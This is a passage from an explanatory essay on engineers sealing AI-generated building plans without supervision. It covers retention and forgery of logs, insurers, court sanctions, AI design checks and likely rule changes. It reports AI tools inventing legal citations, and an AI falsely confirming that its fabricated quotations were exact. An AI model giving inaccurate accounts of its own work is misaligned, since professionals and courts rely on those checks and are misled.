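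The provider's record of a conversation may also be deleted before anyone suspects a problem. According to Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, its Fable models require 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. This is a condition of using the models, not a promise to store evidence for licensing boards. A user can save the conversation for longer, but an engineer with something to hide is unlikely to. The wet insulation in Minnesota appeared about two months after the engineer signed the plans, and the Ontario homeowner began to worry more than three years after the seals were applied.

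An engineer could also fake the log. An AI system could write a month of sensible questions and corrections in a few minutes. Dates held by the software company would expose a crude attempt, but only if a board or court obtained them. After Hurricane Sandy, homeowners' lawsuits brought to light the tracked changes that showed who had rewritten a report.

Logs would therefore help most in a state like North Carolina, where engineers have to prove that they supervised the work. In states where the board has to prove that the engineer didn't, a missing log mostly helps the engineer.

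### Insurers and courts

Insurers can look for plan stamping before anyone complains. When an engineer renews a policy, the insurer can ask how many designs the engineer sealed last year, who prepared them and how the engineer checked AI output. The insurer might learn more from the number of designs alone than a board learns from a year of investigations. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover.

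An insurer cares about claims, so if AI-generated roofs rarely fail, it has little financial reason to ask whether anyone supervised their design. Insurance can even make supervision worse if a policy covers only one or two named engineers, who then seal everything. The most determined plan stamper may also have no insurance, and a homeowner who buys a stamp online may never ask about it.

Courts can make an engineer pay damages for a bad design whether or not the licensing board acts. The Hyatt Regency decision would make it hard for an engineer in Missouri to blame the software. The court refused to let the engineers rely on fabricators' employees, partly because the board had no power to discipline those employees, and the board has no power over an AI system either. The decision depended on Missouri's statute, but judges elsewhere would probably not be much more sympathetic.

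Lawyers have already faced similar discipline for filing documents that contain AI errors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that briefs in a patent case contained AI-generated citations and statements that nobody had checked before filing. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who took responsibility, revoked his admission to the court and referred him for discipline. Two lawyers from another firm had to pay $3,000 each.

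In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief with invented content and his false statements about using AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, then suspended him from immigration practice for six months. The Ontario engineer who relied on a drawing's address when he sealed it lost his licence for three weeks.

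Engineers are unlikely to get caught as easily as lawyers. A lawyer's false citation is simple to check, and opposing counsel is paid to look for it. In Kansas, the opposing party exposed the errors in its reply brief. No opposing party checks a set of house plans, because the owner, the designer and the engineer all want the permit.

Courts can be lenient with a person who only supplied a signature. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway. His position was similar to that of an engineer who adds a local seal to a design that somebody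 finished elsewhere.

### When a second AI checks the first

Perhaps another AI system could check AI designs when engineers don't have time, but a California patent attorney who had one AI system check another's work in 2025 still ended up with false citations. He was preparing a chart for a lawsuit to explain what certain terms in two patents meant, with quotations from the patents and their official history. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* (2025) reports that 46 of the 48 citations were false.

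The attorney said he had uploaded the documents and asked the first AI to confirm that the quotations were exact, which it did. He asked it to check its work again, then gave the results to a different AI, which missed the errors and "compounded the problem". He told the judge that neither tool was consumer-grade.

The patent office publicly reprimanded the attorney in an order posted on August 27, 2026, sixteen months after the hearing. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*, notes that the AI had invented citations to the patent's own record instead of the usual false case law. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, emphasizes that the second tool also failed. Two years earlier, the patent office had warned practitioners who appear before its boards, in guidance quoted in the title of IPWatchdog's *Simply assuming the accuracy of an AI tool* (2024). The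 attorney did slightly more than assume, since he asked a second program to check the first, but he still had not opened the documents.

This is a single case with 2025 tools, and better tools might have caught the errors. Stronger evidence comes from structural design. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes changes to a building's frame and a structural analysis program checks whether the frame meets the code. When they replaced the analysis program with a language model and kept everything else the same, 58.43% of the designs that model accepted did not comply. An engineer who relied on its check would therefore have sealed mostly noncompliant designs.

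The analysis program was a much more reliable check, but designs that passed it could still fail other tests. In the best of the main runs, 91% of the designs met the code checks the system was trying to meet. Only 61% also passed a test with recorded earthquake motions the system had not seen, and 36% passed every test, including one on beam proportions. Jiang and colleagues used fairly cheap models, so stronger ones might do better.

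These results fit a caution quoted in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026). Chiarello and colleagues analysed 15,355 papers on engineering design and concluded that a language model is not a calculator and can't take on safety-critical design alone. Connecting it to an analysis program helps a good deal, but the program can only test the building described to it. If a contractor says the roof has trusses when it has rafters, even a correct calculation won't apply to the actual roof.

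AI review of drawings is also improving. For *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real construction documents and asked AI agents to find them. The agents often failed because they couldn't locate the right sheet, and better document-reading software raised their scores on technical questions about details by 32 points. By November this was hardly a problem for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which answered 94.5% of the multi-sheet questions in *CivilCADBench* even when it had to find the pages itself.

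Firms have started to use such tools as a first filter. One start-up's software checks entire drawing sets before a senior engineer reviews them, according to Engineering News-Record's *Construction Quality Startup Structured AI Raises $4.2M Seed Round* (2026). The engineering firm Syska Hennessy, which is also an investor in the start-up, has been testing the software. The article gives no error rates.

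Used this way, AI could make an honest engineer's review faster and better. It could also lead a busy engineer to believe the review has already been done. Under an involvement rule, checking a design with a second AI or a good analysis program does not put the engineer in responsible charge, because the check comes after somebody else has made the design decisions.

### Removing the seal

Legislatures could reduce plan stamping at once by no longer requiring the seal. This change is furthest along in rooftop solar. A 2022 California law, SB 379, requires most cities and counties to offer automated online permits for ordinary home systems. With software such as SolarAPP+, the contractor enters the equipment and roof details, and the program issues a permit if they comply with the code. A system on a simple roof may not need an engineer's seal.

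For standard systems this seems a reasonable tradeoff, because an engineer who never visits the house mostly relies on the contractor's information anyway, and an inspector can still look at the finished work. As before, the weakness is that a contractor who enters the wrong roof framing will get a permit based on that error.

California's AB 253, passed in 2025, lets an applicant hire a private professional to check the plans for a small residential building if the local building department can't do it within 30 days. The law leaves the designer's seal in place but moves the second check from a public employee to someone the applicant pays. That can save months when the department has a backlog. It also resembles the arrangement in Miami, where the bridge designer chose the reviewer and bargained down the fee.

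AI makes private plan review riskier. A designer could generate the plans, an engineer could seal them after a glance, and the private reviewer could run them through another AI system and sign the result. The department would then receive plans with two professional signatures that people had examined for perhaps ten minutes in total. A private reviewer who does the job properly would be an improvement on an overworked plan checker, so the law's effect depends on whether anyone audits the reviewers. New York City's experience with self-certified plans suggests that such audits find many problems and then fall behind.

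If a million solar roofs in California no longer needed a seal, the number of improper seals would fall even if nobody looked at the roofs more closely. The number of designs that no competent person has examined would measure the risk better, but no public body seems to collect it.

### Four forecasts

AI could lead to more seals on unsupervised designs, more disciplinary cases, more building failures and looser rules. These don't have to happen together, and the historical record supports some predictions much better than others.

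AI will probably lead engineers to seal more designs that they did not supervise. The closest precedent followed Hurricane Sandy, when insurers suddenly needed thousands of engineering reports and there were too few experienced engineers to write them. Some firms changed the engineers' conclusions or, according to sworn evidence, reused their seals. This is moderate support for the forecast because it shows how firms can behave when they need signatures faster than engineers can do the work. But the emergency was short, and estimates of the number of altered reports vary enormously. AI-assisted design will also grow more slowly than demand for reports did after Sandy, which gives engineers time to adapt, and supervision may get cheaper.

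Random audits of 300 sealed designs now and 300 more in three years could refute this forecast. It would be wrong if the share without any sign of supervision stayed the same while AI-generated designs became common. Samples of that size would probably reveal a rise from 2% to 6%, but not one from 2% to 3%.

Disciplinary cases for plan stamping are unlikely to rise nearly as much. The Florida complaints are fairly strong evidence for this, since only three of the first 217 alleged a lack of responsible charge and none had led to discipline. Some AI cases will surely appear, as they have for lawyers, but boards will probably charge most of them as negligence, which is easier to prove. The forecast would be wrong if the larger state boards began to publish several orders a year against engineers who had sealed AI-generated designs without supervising them. That could happen if a register or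 an insurer's data made those engineers easier to find.

Nobody can forecast building failures with much confidence. The bridge collapse in Miami and the Hyatt Regency walkways show that a missed flaw in a connection can cause a deadly collapse. But both were unusual structures, and in both cases the designer's own firm made the mistake. The record for ordinary buildings is less alarming. When other engineers re-inspected the buildings covered by the dead engineer's forged reports in Florida, they found no safety hazards. Safety margins hide many errors, though, and a weak beam may stand for twenty years before a load breaks it.

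A visible increase in collapses within the next few years therefore seems unlikely, even if unsupervised seals become much more common. An increase in small defects, such as cracks and sagging floors, is more plausible, but AI could reduce these if it replaces careless drafters. Insurers could test this forecast sooner than anyone else by comparing claims on AI-assisted designs with claims on similar designs by people. A clearly higher rate of structural claims on the AI-assisted designs would count against the forecast, as would a cluster of failures caused by one AI system repeating the same mistake.

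The record best supports the prediction that the rules will be relaxed. In 1990 the NSPE panel changed its requirement from a detailed check to a check in "some detail" after engineers said the original was impossible to meet. Florida let truss engineers seal one index sheet instead of every drawing. To clear a backlog, New York City stopped checking many plans in advance, and California automated solar permits. In each case the rule changed to fit the existing volume of work. If thousands of AI-generated designs wait for a few engineers, builders will ask for looser rules again, and many legislators will sympathise because housing is expensive.

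The main counterexample is Japan, where reviews became stricter after a scandal and housing starts then fell by 44%. A board can also loosen one part of a rule while tightening another, as North Carolina's did when it let engineers supervise people outside their firm but required them to keep proof. So a likely path is that rules relax gradually for small, standard buildings and tighten suddenly if a structure collapses. This forecast would be wrong if, over the next five years, most states kept their seal requirements and adopted stricter record-keeping rules or limits on volume, and none of them made it easier to seal or build from an AI-generated design.
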